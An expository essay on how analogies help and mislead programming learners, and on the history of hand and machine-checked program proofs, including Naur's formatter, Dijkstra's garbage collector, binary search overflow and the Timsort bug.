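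The evidence suggests that analogies and examples help people find ideas, but it also shows that they are unreliable without a hint. This does little harm in the domino puzzle, because once somebody has the colouring, the proof works without mentioning chess, bread or butter.

### A computer made of familiar things

Learning what a program is differs from solving a single puzzle, because beginners keep applying the first explanation to cases the teacher never mentioned. Starting in the 1970s, the educational psychologist Richard Mayer tested whether beginners learn better with a concrete model of the computer. The model represented memory as an erasable scoreboard, input as a ticket window, and the program as a shopping list with an arrow pointing at the current line.

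Mayer and Bromage (1980), *Difference recall protocols for technical texts due to advance organizers*, describes two experiments in which 108 undergraduates read a text about a new programming language. Some had introductory material of this sort before the text and others had it afterwards. Those who had it first remembered more of the conceptual content. Since only the order differed, the benefit probably came from having the model in mind while reading. In other experiments by Mayer, the model helped most with programs unlike those in the lesson and gave no advantage on programs very similar to them. Ramadhan (1992) cites the general conclusion that novices learn a language more effectively with a concrete model of the underlying machine.

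Remembering a text does not show that a student can write a correct program, and Mayer did not compare the model with proof rules. Dijkstra would have disliked the model because its arrow moving down a shopping list encourages students to imagine the program running. The results are evidence that operational reasoning helps beginners, at least on short programs.

Dijkstra's objection to treating programs as people has much stronger support. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described errors that beginners from primary school to college make in any programming language. Some assume that several lines of a program are active at once. *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, a mailing-list post that discusses Pea's work, gives the example of a program that prints "Hello" if the variable Size is 10, then runs a loop that changes Size. A beginner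 may expect "Hello" to appear as soon as the loop brings Size to 10, although the machine has already finished the test. Other beginners assume the program has foresight, or leave out instructions because they think the computer will know what they meant. Pea traced all these errors to one "superbug", the belief that a hidden mind in the language interprets what the programmer writes.

This is the mistake Dijkstra had in mind when he proposed fining people for saying that programs want things. But Pea calls assuming a hidden mind a default strategy, which suggests that beginners do it without encouragement from their teachers. Banning the vocabulary might not remove the belief. Pea's article classifies errors and does not compare ways of teaching. One obvious remedy for the confusion about Size is to follow the program line by line and see that the test is over before the loop begins, which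 is again operational reasoning.

Lister (2020), in *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, builds a theory around tracing of this kind. He argues that novices at first cannot trace code, then can trace it but do nothing else, and only later begin to reason about it abstractly. He thinks the main failure of traditional teaching is to assume that novices start with abstract reasoning. Dijkstra's course made that assumption deliberately. If Lister is right, most first-year students would struggle with the course, whatever they might gain from it later. However, people who learned programming in the usual way are weak evidence about people who might begin with proof rules, because the stages could partly be a product of the usual teaching.

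### Boxes and labels

Beginners learn about variables early, and teachers often explain a variable as a box with a value inside. Van Der Werf, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this explanation to be common in online programming courses, and thought it stressed storing values more than naming them. The box is a poor analogy for reassignment. When a program sets x to 5 and then to 7, the 7 replaces the 5, but a real box can hold both.

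Hermans, Swidan and colleagues (2018), in *Thinking out of the Box*, tested this at a science museum in Amsterdam on 496 visitors, 322 of them children and the rest parents. They randomly assigned 244 people to a short lesson that explained a variable as a box and 252 to one that explained it as a label on a value. The first lesson used phrases such as "x contains 5" and the second "x is 5". Everyone then answered questions about small programs in Scratch, a language for children in which programmers snap blocks together. These are some of the results:

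| Program and question | Right answer | Box group correct | Label group correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set points to 2. What is points + 5? | 7 | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| Set points to 4, change it by 2. What is points? | 6 | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Set points to 0, then to 2. What is points? | 2 | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Set a to 10, b to 20, then a to b. What is a? | 20 | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Set name to Karl, then to Hassan. What is name? | Hassan | 20.9% | 27.8% |

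The box group did better on most of the questions that set a variable once, and the label group did significantly better at finding the value of the variable `a`. On the question about names, the gap in correct answers was not statistically significant. But when Hermans and colleagues also classified the written explanations, the box group was significantly more likely to think the variable held both names. Some people answered "KarlHassan", and others answered "KarlSan".

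With numbers, the most common mistake was to add the values together and say that a was 30. The researchers had not expected this mistake, which many people in both groups made. One participant explained that "these are like sums in arithmetic class". These people were misled more by their own analogy than by the teacher's. However, an earlier question had asked for an addition, which may have prompted them to add here too.

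The study is large for its field, but its results are less firm than the percentages suggest. With ten questions, some differences can pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance by chance. If that threshold is divided by ten, a common and rather strict correction, only the label group's advantage on the question about the value of a remains significant. The test also used the wording of each group's lesson, asking the box group what was "stored in" a variable and the label group what it "is", so some of the difference may come from the questions. Museum visitors who volunteer for a programming lesson are not typical students, and nobody tested them again a week later.

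The study also had no group that learned without a metaphor. Van der Werf, Hermans and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment by Doukakis and colleagues in which using an analogy appeared better than using none. They leave open whether teachers should stop using the box metaphor entirely. Mayer's scoreboard might be a better choice, since writing a new score means erasing the old one.

Teachers and students can now get analogies from AI models. In *Like a Nesting Doll* (2024), Seth Bernstein and colleagues had more than 350 first-year students ask ChatGPT for analogies for recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on a smaller version of the problem. Students who named a topic they cared about got more varied analogies, and many reported that the exercise had improved their understanding. These reports are weak evidence, because somebody who pictures Karl and Hassan side by side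 in a box may also feel that they understand variables.

The classroom results support Guzdial's view of how people begin to learn and Dijkstra's view of the errors that follow when they take an analogy too far. Hermans and colleagues ask whether teachers should abandon the box analogy or correct it later, but they cannot tell from their experiment.

### When the comparison is the argument

None of these experiments supports using an analogy to justify a conclusion, and some show the danger of doing so. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students first had to think of ways for the general to capture the fortress, and then worked on the tumour. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a single road, one after another, 10 then proposed spreading the radiation treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That does not work in this problem, because rays along a single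 path affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally, however long the doctor waits between doses. The analogy suggested a bad idea as readily as the attack story had suggested a good one. The students were told to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected, so some of the 10 may not have believed in it.

The doctor's good idea needs as much checking as the bad one. The story of a general whose small groups of soldiers capture a fortress together can't establish whether weak rays add up at a tumour, because that depends on how rays behave.

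The conclusion "KarlHassan" follows soundly from the box analogy, since two things put into a box are both in the box. It is wrong because a variable holds only one value at a time, and nothing in the analogy reveals this. Hoare's assignment rule reveals it by substitution. Putting Hassan in place of name in the statement "name = Hassan" gives "Hassan = Hassan", which is true whatever name was before, so the earlier value Karl cannot matter.

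### A trial of formal methods

Researchers have tested analogy much more than Dijkstra's own proposal, training in exact reasoning. The first attempt at a classroom experiment on such training was *Formal Methods Application* (2002), by Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson. They compared students who volunteered for a curriculum in formal methods with students on the ordinary curriculum. The volunteers took an extra course on deriving programs from specifications, and their data structures course included proof rules. Students in both groups then wrote programs, mostly in pairs, to simulate a set of elevators.

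All six teams with formal training wrote programs that passed all six of the researchers' tests, while only five of the eleven other teams did. The two groups had similar scores on a standard college entrance test, and Sobel and Clarkson concluded that formal analysis had made the difference.

Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, argued that the experiment could not support this. The students chose their own groups, and those who chose formal methods had signed up for a harder programme. Similar entrance scores do not show that the groups were equally motivated. The volunteers also had more teaching, and probably knew what their instructors hoped to find. The main objection, as Berry has since restated it, is that the better students may have chosen the formal course, and better students write better programs.

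A later test of analytic skill gave some evidence of this. The formal methods students answered 36 per cent more questions correctly than the average final-year student in the subject. Berry and Tichy thought the gap too large for the training alone to explain. That is plausible, but the students took the test after their formal courses, so it does not measure how able they were at the start.

Nobody recorded how the other teams had worked. Some may have started coding without any design, in which case the experiment compared formal analysis with no analysis. A careful informal method might have done just as well.

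The measure of success was also weak. The programs averaged only 129 lines, but an elevator can face a great many situations, and six tests sample very few of them. Dijkstra himself held that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, so by his standard passing six tests was poor evidence for formal methods. Berry and Tichy suggested generating a large number of tests automatically and comparing every program's output with that of a trusted one. There were also so few teams that if a single formal team had failed one test, the difference between the groups would no longer have been statistically significant.

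Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, defended the experiment as valid. They attributed many of the supposed faults to their critics' misunderstandings and called others inherent in educational experiments. The second point is a fair defence of their conduct, since Berry and Tichy had themselves accepted that a university could not force students to take the course. But self-selection, even when unavoidable, seriously weakens a conclusion about what caused the better programs.

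Berry and Tichy proposed getting round this by training everyone in formal methods, then randomly assigning teams to a formal or informal solution just before the task. This would test whether using formal methods improves a program, but it would not show how learning them affects a programmer, because everyone would have had the training. Neither design would test Dijkstra's course, since students in both could run their programs and think in any analogies they liked.

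Berry and Tichy also faulted Sobel and Clarkson for not discussing a 1997 study of professional work. In it, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton examined an air traffic control information system of about 200,000 lines of code, parts of which its developers had designed formally. Pfleeger and Hatton analysed more than 3,000 fault reports from before delivery and 273 from afterwards. They found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code than informal design, but concluded that formal design combined with other techniques had yielded highly reliable code. Their case study covered one system, without random assignment, and concerned formal design rather than complete proofs of the finished program.

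## Two published hand proofs that were wrong

Parnas and Hamming told Dijkstra that people make mistakes in proofs, and two hand proofs of short programs support their point. One accompanied a text-formatting program by Peter Naur, and readers were still finding new faults in the program six years later. Dijkstra wrote the other and withdrew it before a journal could print it, but a later researcher published much the same mistake.

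### Breaking text into lines

In 1969 Naur, a Danish computer scientist, published a program of about 25 lines with an informal proof that it was correct. It takes a text made of words separated by blanks or newline characters and rearranges it into lines. Naur gave three rules. A line may break only where the text has a blank or a newline, each line must be as full as possible, and no line may have more than a fixed number of characters, MAXPOS. The program works roughly like this, where fill counts the characters already on the current line:

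```
fill := 0
word := empty
repeat:
    read the next character c
    if c is a blank or a newline:
        if fill + 1 + length(word) ≤ MAXPOS:
            print a blank
            fill := fill + 1
        else:
            print a newline
            fill := 0
        print word
        fill := fill + length(word)
        word := empty
    else if length(word) = MAXPOS:
        stop with an alarm
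    else:
        add c to word
```

Suppose MAXPOS is 10 and the text is "to be or not", with nothing after the final t. The output should be "to be or" on one line and "not" on the next. The program prints a blank, then "to be or", and then waits for another character. It never prints "not", because it prints a word only after reading the blank or newline that follows it. It also never stops, because the loop ends only with the alarm for a word longer than MAXPOS.

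The blank at the start looks untidy and can also make the program break Naur's second rule. If MAXPOS is 8, "to be or" fits exactly on one line, but the extra blank takes one of the eight places, so the program moves "or" to a second line.

Naur's argument attached statements to points in the program. Gerhart's *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976) includes a survey of published errors, written with Lawrence Yelowitz, that identifies one of these statements as false. The statement is that the character before the stored word was a blank or a newline that the program has not yet printed. This is true of every word except the first, which may have nothing before it, so the statement is not an invariant. The program prints a separator for the first word anyway, which produces the unwanted blank.

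### Six years of readers

Burt Leavenworth noticed the unwanted blank when he reviewed the article in 1970. A year later Ralph London, a specialist in program proof, found three more faults, including the failure to stop. He published a corrected program with a more formal proof. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found three faults that London had missed, one of which was the lost last word. Stephen Schach, who tells this history in a software engineering textbook, counts seven faults. He points out that running the program on test data, such as the examples in Naur's article, would have revealed four of them.

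The sequence is awkward for Dijkstra. London was good at proofs and knew that this one had already failed, yet in his own proof he missed a fault that a single sample text reveals. Goodenough and Gerhart came to the program through their work on testing, and in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) they even proved a theorem that well-chosen tests can show the absence of errors. They call a rule for choosing tests reliable if a program either passes all the sets of tests the rule allows or fails them all, and valid if a program with an error fails at least one of those sets. If the rule is both, passing one set shows that the program is correct, because a program with an error would fail every set. The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, but showing that a rule is reliable for a particular program is hard and takes the kind of reasoning Dijkstra wanted.

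Some of the trouble was in Naur's three rules. They leave open what to do with two blanks in a row, or how a text ends. For one kind of input they are impossible to obey:

| Case | What the program does | Where the fault lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "to be or" with MAXPOS = 8 | Puts "or" on a new line | Program, which breaks the second rule |
| Last word with nothing after it | Never prints it | Program, though the rules do not say how a text ends |
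| Two blanks in a row | Prints both | Specification, which does not say whether to keep both |
| A 12-letter word with MAXPOS = 10 | Stops with an alarm | Specification, since no output can obey all three rules |

Gerhart and Yelowitz traced the program's failure to its specification. When Goodenough and Gerhart tried to write a better one, they concluded that no English version could avoid both ambiguity and excessive length. Bertrand Meyer examined their attempt in 1985. *On formalism in specifications* (Colyer, 2016) recounts that Meyer admired its care but found six of his "seven sins" of specification in it. For example, the text requires correct output up to the point of an error without defining that point. If a word is too long, the point could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the previous word. Meyer wrote a mathematical specification, which forced him to settle such questions,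 and then used it to write a short English one.

Gerhart and Yelowitz found mistakes like Naur's in work by several leading advocates of careful programming, and one in Gerhart's own. She had proved a program for magic squares correct. In a magic square, all the rows, columns and main diagonals have the same sum, and the square contains each of the numbers from 1 to N². Gerhart forgot to include the second requirement in her specification, so a square full of zeros satisfies it. She explained that she had become absorbed in the number theory that the proof needed. A sorting procedure by Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal, used a variable that might not yet have a value. The fault was found in a class exercise on laying out the program's text. Gerhart and Yelowitz came across these errors in their ordinary reading, so their survey cannot show how common such errors were. They judged most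 of the errors minor and thought the programs were well designed.

### Collecting garbage while the program runs

A program that builds lists or trees stores them in pieces of memory called nodes, which refer to one another. It can reach a node only by following references from one of a few fixed starting points, called roots. Nodes it can't reach are garbage, and a garbage collector finds them so that the program can reuse their memory. Early collectors halted the program while they worked. Dijkstra, Leslie Lamport and three colleagues designed one that runs alongside the program on a second processor, and published it in 1978 as *On-the-fly Garbage Collection*.

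Their collector works in rounds and gives each node a colour. White means that it has not yet found the node in this round, grey that it has found the node but not examined its references, and black that it has also examined the references. The collector starts a round by turning the roots grey. It then repeatedly takes a grey node, turns any white nodes it refers to grey, and makes the node itself black. When no grey nodes remain, every white node should be garbage. The collector frees the white nodes and turns the rest white for the next round.

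But the program keeps changing references while this goes on. It might copy a reference to a white node into a black one, which the collector will not examine again, and then delete the original. So whenever the program points a reference at a white node, it also turns that node grey. These are two separate steps, and the collector can do any amount of work between them.

Colouring the node first looks safer, because the program then seems never to make a black node refer to a white one. But suppose A and C are roots, C refers to B, and the program is about to make A refer to B as well:

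| Event | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program colours B | grey | grey | grey |
| The collector finishes its round and resets the colours | white | white | white |
| The collector starts a new round and examines A | black | white | grey |
| The program makes A refer to B | black | white | grey |
| The program deletes C's reference to B | black | white | grey |
| The collector examines C | black | white | black |

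No grey nodes are left and B is white, so the collector frees B while the program is still using it. In the opposite order, the program makes A refer to B and then colours B. It cannot delete C's reference to B until it has done both, so the collector can still find B through C until then.

The failure occurs only if the program pauses between two adjacent steps long enough for the collector to finish one round and begin another. Someone imagining the run is likely to picture the two steps happening close together. There are also too many possible runs to imagine them all, since even two processes of ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 orders.

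Klaus Havelund, who later verified a version of the algorithm by machine, reports that Dijkstra and his colleagues had at first chosen the unsafe order. According to Lamport, Dijkstra had already submitted the paper when somebody found an error, and he withdrew it. Lamport says he had found the proof so convincing that he expected the error to be trivial. When he tried to write a more rigorous proof based on invariants, he found a serious error within about 15 minutes.

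According to Lamport, Dijkstra had based his proof on how the program behaves as it runs, which is close to what Dijkstra later condemned as operational reasoning. Lamport thought of a fix and spent two days proving it correct, which convinced him that it worked but gave him no intuitive idea why. Dijkstra found a different fix and again argued from the program's behaviour, though he agreed to rely on that somewhat less in the published version.

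In 1984 Mordechai Ben-Ari published a simpler collector with two colours, and argued that the unsafe order, colouring first, would work too. Jan van de Snepscheut and Carl Pixley later gave counterexamples. Ben-Ari's main algorithm was correct, but his proof that it never frees a node in use contained a mistake. Pixley's proof essentially repeated the mistake, which went unnoticed for about ten years until David Russinoff tried to prove the algorithm with a machine checker. Havelund then proved the algorithm again with another checker, PVS. In 2015 Peter Gammie, Tony Hosking and Kai Engelhardt published a machine-checked proof of a more realistic collector, which allows for delayed writes to memory on x86 processors.

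A wrong proof therefore does not imply a wrong program, and one correct statement about this collector went a decade without a correct published proof. Careful readers caught some of the mistakes, but the one readers missed longest came to light when Russinoff had to justify every step in a machine-checked proof.

### Why people believe theorems

A year after the collector appeared, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, confidence in a proof grows through a social process, and writing the proof down is only one step. A mathematician tells colleagues about the proof, and they may find it dull or spot a hole. If it survives, referees read it, then a wider audience. People restate it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise the theorem, use it in further work and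 connect it with other fields. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and others have brought the total to more than fifty.

De Millo and colleagues offer as evidence a list of errors, mostly by very good mathematicians. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Hardy and Littlewood presented their first joint result in 1911 but never published it, because they discovered the proof was wrong. In a short historical sketch in a book on set theory, De Millo and colleagues found five footnotes in a row about failed constructions, withdrawn results and refuted claims. They also describe an American group and a Japanese group that proved contradictory results about the same object in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third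 group then supported the Americans. According to an earlier version of the paper, presented in 1977, the episode so unsettled one of the Americans that he gave up mathematics.

These two cases show that published proofs can be wrong, but not how often they are. Shape of Code, a blog about evidence in software engineering, cites a sample of 51 reviews of published proofs in which about a third of the proofs had serious errors that were not easy to correct. It is far from certain that the sample was random, and even a random sample this small would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The blog adds that many flawed proofs are of true theorems, as Ben-Ari's was.

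De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs of programs could never go through the same process. A 300-line program might need 20,000 lines of proof, all of it shallow algebra, and nobody would sketch that for a colleague or read it for pleasure. They concluded that people could only accept such a proof on faith or reject it. They allowed that proofs of short algorithms are different, because people do read and discuss them. Naur's program and the collector are both short enough to fit this exception, and readers did find most of their faults, but it took them years.

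De Millo, Lipton and Perlis denied that large systems are simply many algorithms put together. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 rates of pay, and by one estimate over half the code in any real system consists of user interfaces and error messages. They also wrote that changing one bit can ruin a program. Dijkstra made the same point in 1988 and concluded that only proof would do, whereas they thought proof was hopeless because real programs change constantly and there was no reason to think that a proof of one version would carry over to the next. The shared premise doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how much work it takes to repair a proof.

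Critics of program proof also use analogies, and this paper is built on one. It accepts that programming resembles mathematics but matches the parts differently than its opponents do. A specification corresponds to a theorem, a program to its proof, and a verification to the complete formal derivation that mathematicians imagine behind a proof but almost never write. The analogy is a good guide to what happens to verifications only as long as people have to read them.

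### The replies

Dijkstra answered the 1977 version in EWD638, a manuscript titled "A political pamphlet from the middle ages". He later argued that notation can shorten proofs, which may be true for the dominoes or for division, but it does not help with 3,000 rates of pay.

The journal printed letters for and against the paper by De Millo and colleagues. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that it had explained why he should not seek formal proofs of his company's programs. Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that he did not think a general election could decide which. He was right about truth, but De Millo and colleagues were asking why anybody should be confident, and Lamport himself had been confident of Dijkstra's faulty proof. His earlier work on the collector was a better reply, because trying to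 be rigorous had exposed an error that an informal argument had missed.

The argument was still going three decades later. Donaldson (2010) reports that Moshe Vardi, then editor of the same journal, called the paper misguided in an editorial, which upset its two surviving authors. Donaldson disagreed with Vardi but thought that verification had progressed since the paper appeared. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, discussed a similar charge that he had heard from Harry Lewis, the editor of a collection of classic papers that was to include this one. Before discussing the paper with Lewis's class, Lipton (2022), in *Discussion About Proving—Again*, introduced it with its opening lines, which grant that programming should perhaps become more like mathematics, "but not in the way they seem to think", a position that has held up better than the paper's "bound to fail" claim.

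### What machine checking changes

The 1977 paper considered a system in which people write proofs and a machine checks them. It dismissed the idea because the human prover would still make mistakes that no community would examine. This objection is wrong for mistaken steps, because a proof checker without soundness bugs catches every one in all 20,000 lines, however dull they are. The Americans and the Japanese could have settled their dispute this way, since a sound checker working from consistent axioms cannot accept proofs of two contradictory results. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, so the paper's first example of a false proof now has a checked replacement.

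De Millo and colleagues also argued that mathematicians' errors "are corrected, not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians". Russinoff's discovery does not fit that contrast, because a person made it using formal logic. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof is a social activity, but argue that formal verification is "not antithetical" to it and should make collaboration easier. Shared libraries of checked proofs support their argument, because people reuse, generalise and connect the theorems in them, as the 1979 paper said they must, without first having to check every line.

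The prediction that fully automatic verification was out of reach has also weakened. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), which summarises an essay by Gavran, says that tools built on AI models are quickly closing the gap. It cites Igor Konnov's recent Lean proof that Ben-Or's protocol, a method for getting computers to agree when some of them fail, is safe. The argument from constant change depends on proofs being hard to repair after a program changes, and such tools make repair easier. A checker can at least show which steps no longer work.

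Understanding is harder to automate. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that a good proof makes us wiser. Lamport's two-day proof gave him good reason to trust his repair, but it did not make him wiser. Somebody who has to modify a program needs to know why it works, and they cannot learn that from a machine's acceptance of the proof.

De Millo and colleagues feared that a programmer who saw the message "VERIFIED" would remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors in running programs because such errors "should not occur in verified programs". Aktagon rejects this worry as assuming the worst about tools and engineers, but the Euclid designers were specialists, and they had stated in writing that verified programs should not have these errors. Paulson dismisses Fetzer's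 claim that proofs cannot reach physical machines, but he praises Avra Cohn's critique of exaggerated claims about what people had verified. A label that states the exact property proved and the proof's assumptions would answer much of the objection.

People still have to read the specification. De Millo and colleagues observed that what people want from a program begins as an informal idea, so turning it into a formal specification must be an informal step. Aktagon agrees that this step remains unverified, though newer specification languages let people try out difficult cases before they write the program. De Millo and colleagues also objected that a specification is an independent check only if nobody adjusts it to match the program, which in practice people do. Aktagon answers that when the two conflict, a person decides which to change. That works if the person compares both with the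 original purpose instead of changing whichever is easier.

A machine checker would have rejected Naur's statement about the first word. It would have found no error in Gerhart's magic square, because the fault was an omission in the specification, which allows a square full of zeros. To catch such omissions, Gerhart and Yelowitz suggested looking for the shortest absurd program that satisfies the specification, and giving the specification to a critical reader who does not know the problem. Gerhart first learned of her omission from a story about a professor who had set the magic square as an exercise with the same requirement missing. One student handed in the program that fills the square with zeros.

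## Binary search and Timsort on real machines

The proofs of Naur's program and the garbage collector contained false steps. The proof of binary search had none, but the program still crashed on real computers because the proof applied only to integers of unlimited size, and those computers limited how large an integer could be. By contrast, an attempt to prove Timsort correct revealed that this sorting program could crash, even though it had been in heavy use for years.

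### A midpoint below zero

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the one it wants, and doing the same with what is left. A billion items take at most 30 looks. Jon Bentley used it in *Programming Pearls* (1986), a book for working programmers, to teach them to reason with invariants. The program is essentially this, for an array a with positions 0 to n − 1:

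```
low := 0
high := n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:
        low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:
        high := mid − 1
    else:
        stop: the key is at mid
stop: the key is not in the array
```

The invariant is that if the key is in the array, it is somewhere from low to high. At the start, that range is the whole array. If a[mid] is less than the key, then so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and the program can safely move low to mid + 1. The same argument in reverse covers high. Since mid lies between low and high, each pass removes at least one position from the range, so the loop must stop. If it stops with an empty range, the key is not in the array.

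As a doctoral student, Joshua Bloch heard Bentley lecture on binary search, and he later wrote the binary search in Java's standard library. It had been in use for about nine years when it broke somebody's program. Bloch (2006) explained in *Extra, Extra* that the fault was in the line that computes `mid`. Bentley's program had the same fault.

Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and go up to 2,147,483,647. A sum that is too large wraps round, which means that the machine subtracts 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Suppose low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000:

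| Step | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low + high | 3,100,000,000 | −1,194,967,296 |
| Half of that | 1,550,000,000 | −597,483,648 |

No array has a position −597,483,648, so Java stops with an error, and in C the result is unpredictable. A search for an item near the end of a 1.6-billion-item array would fail before reaching these values, on its second pass, when low is 800,000,000 and high is 1,599,999,999.

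The proof depends on mid lying between low and high. The exact average always does, but the number the machine computes can fall outside that range when low and high add up to more than about two billion. Bentley's book describes the line as setting mid to "the average of l and u", its names for low and high. Machine addition is so similar to ordinary addition that people use the same sign for both, which makes the difference easy to miss. This is the sort of misleading analogy that Dijkstra warned about, and a formal proof does not keep it out if it is already built into the model.

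In the chapter's first exercise, Bentley calls the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asks how to prove the program free of run-time errors such as word overflow. A reader who did the exercise carefully would have found the fault.

One repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number larger than high. Bloch's first repair for C added the two numbers as before and then treated the sum as non-negative. Four days later a blog post, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006), objected that this missed the root of the problem. The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so the program goes wrong before it reinterprets the sum. Bloch changed the line in 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out the problem, and joked that "we know that the program is correct". The corrected line, as printed, has an extra closing bracket and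 will not compile.

Another early reply, *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* (2006), rightly argued that the fault was not in the algorithm. Whether the program is correct depends on what "+" means in the language. The original line is correct in Python, whose integers grow as large as memory allows.

### Fetzer's argument

The overflow looks like a perfect illustration of the objection to program proof that Fetzer had raised in 1988. In *Program verification* he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he called programs "causal models" of those structures, with physical effects that only observation can confirm. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". The journal that printed this, Communications of the ACM, published 14 letters about it in 1989, according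 to William Rapaport's bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?*

The binary search bug supports Fetzer less than it seems to. The processors added as documented, and Java defines integer addition to wrap around on overflow. Anyone who had tried to prove the program correct under those rules would have been unable to show that mid is at least low. The mismatch was between two mathematical descriptions of addition, and using the right one in the proof removes it. Fetzer's argument concerns the remaining difference between the best available description and the machine itself.

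In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) accuses Fetzer of confusing a program, which is a mathematical object, with code, which is what a machine executes. Hähnle says Fetzer showed only that nobody can prove things about code. Proofs about programs would still be of little use if programs and their code often differed. Hähnle thinks they rarely do, because the tools that turn programs into code are robust and computers correct errors in memory and communication. This is probably true, but the claim rests on experience, which Fetzer said a proof could not replace.

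Hähnle also makes the large concession that a proof is relative to a model that people choose for a purpose, and that without such a choice "Fetzer's criticism applies". For example, a Java procedure that returns i + 1 has no single correct description. With exact integers it always returns the next number, but with Java's integers it returns −2,147,483,648 when i is 2,147,483,647. If it also prints i, somebody has to decide whether the description should include the printer.

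Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, has a much shorter refutation. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, and in *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) faults Fetzer for leaving specifications out. Every program on every computer satisfies a specification that is always true, such as "P or not P", and the proof takes a line or two. This refutes the literal claim that verification is impossible, but only with a vacuous specification. The proof needs no assumption about the hardware because the specification places no requirements on it, whereas a proof that the right position will appear on a screen does need one.

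When Ladkin used the same example on a mailing list in 2014, Graydon, another safety researcher, defended what he took to be Fetzer's point. In *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Graydon, 2014), he wrote that safety depends on what software makes real chips do, and that a proof about idealised chips has to be completed with evidence from observation, "Testing, in other words". He thought the reminder was useful because he had met several people who seemed to think a proof also covered the chips.

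The logician Selmer Bringsjord charges Fetzer with refuting himself, like someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. One way to press the charge is to note that Fetzer deduces a conclusion about physical computers. If deduction cannot establish anything about physical things, it cannot establish that conclusion either. Fetzer could answer that his argument starts from a premise he knows by observation, that hardware can fail. But people who verify programs can also start from such a premise. They can combine a proof with the premise "this processor follows its manual" to deduce that the search will find the key, and they should be as confident of that conclusion as they are of the premise.

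Physicists reason in the same way. Paulson points out that Newton's theorems are about a mathematical model of the world, which was accurate enough to land people on the moon but fails for electrons and black holes. Computing has an advantage over physics because people design processors to fit a description. Engineers revise the system when a test contradicts its specification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes, whereas scientists revise a theory of nature when an experiment contradicts it.

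Fetzer remains right on one point, that a proof cannot establish its own premise about the machine. Someone has to check that premise by testing or from long experience, which is possible only once the person claiming a proof has said which machine it assumes. Knowing this in general is not enough. Bentley's book included an exercise about overflow, yet the program still had the fault twenty years later.

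### A rule about three numbers

Tim Peters designed Timsort in 2002 for Python, and Java and Android later adopted it. It divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges neighbouring runs until only one remains. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs in a table, with the newest at the end.

Timsort relies on an invariant to keep its table of run lengths short. Each length must be greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. The lengths therefore grow, counting back from the end, at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), so a few dozen of them add up to more than any array can hold. Java's developers reserved 40 places in the table for large arrays.

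Whenever Timsort adds a run, it merges until the last three lengths obey the rule. The comments in the Java program took for granted that all the earlier lengths would then obey it too. de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give a case in which they do not:

| Event | Lengths in the table |
| --- | --- |
| Every length obeys the rule | 120, 80, 25, 20 |
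| Timsort adds a run of 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 |
| 25 is less than 20 + 30, so it merges 25 and 20 | 120, 80, 45, 30 |
| 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so it stops | 120, 80, 45, 30 |

Now 120 is less than 80 + 45, but Timsort never checks that far back. The list still comes out in the right order. With enough violations like this, however, the table needs more places than Java reserved. An array of 67,108,864 items can require 41 places, and Java crashed when de Gouw and colleagues built one that did.

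The researchers found the bug in 2015 while trying to prove the Java version of Timsort correct with KeY, a proof tool for Java programs. KeY could not show that the fourth length from the end was greater than the next two together, even assuming that the rule held for the last three lengths and for those further back. From this failure, they learned which check was missing and roughly where to put it. To confirm the bug, they worked out an input that would break the program and ran the program on it.

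Somebody had already reported a crash on smaller arrays. Java's developers had responded by raising the stack size for those arrays from 19 to 24, but they had not fixed the broken invariant.

### Two repairs

De Gouw and colleagues suggested two ways to fix Timsort. The first was to check the last four run lengths instead of the last three. In the example, this check would detect that 120 is too small, and Timsort would keep merging until it had a single run of 275. They proved with KeY that this version always finishes and never crashes. Python adopted the fix, and Android adopted a variant that De Gouw's team also verified.

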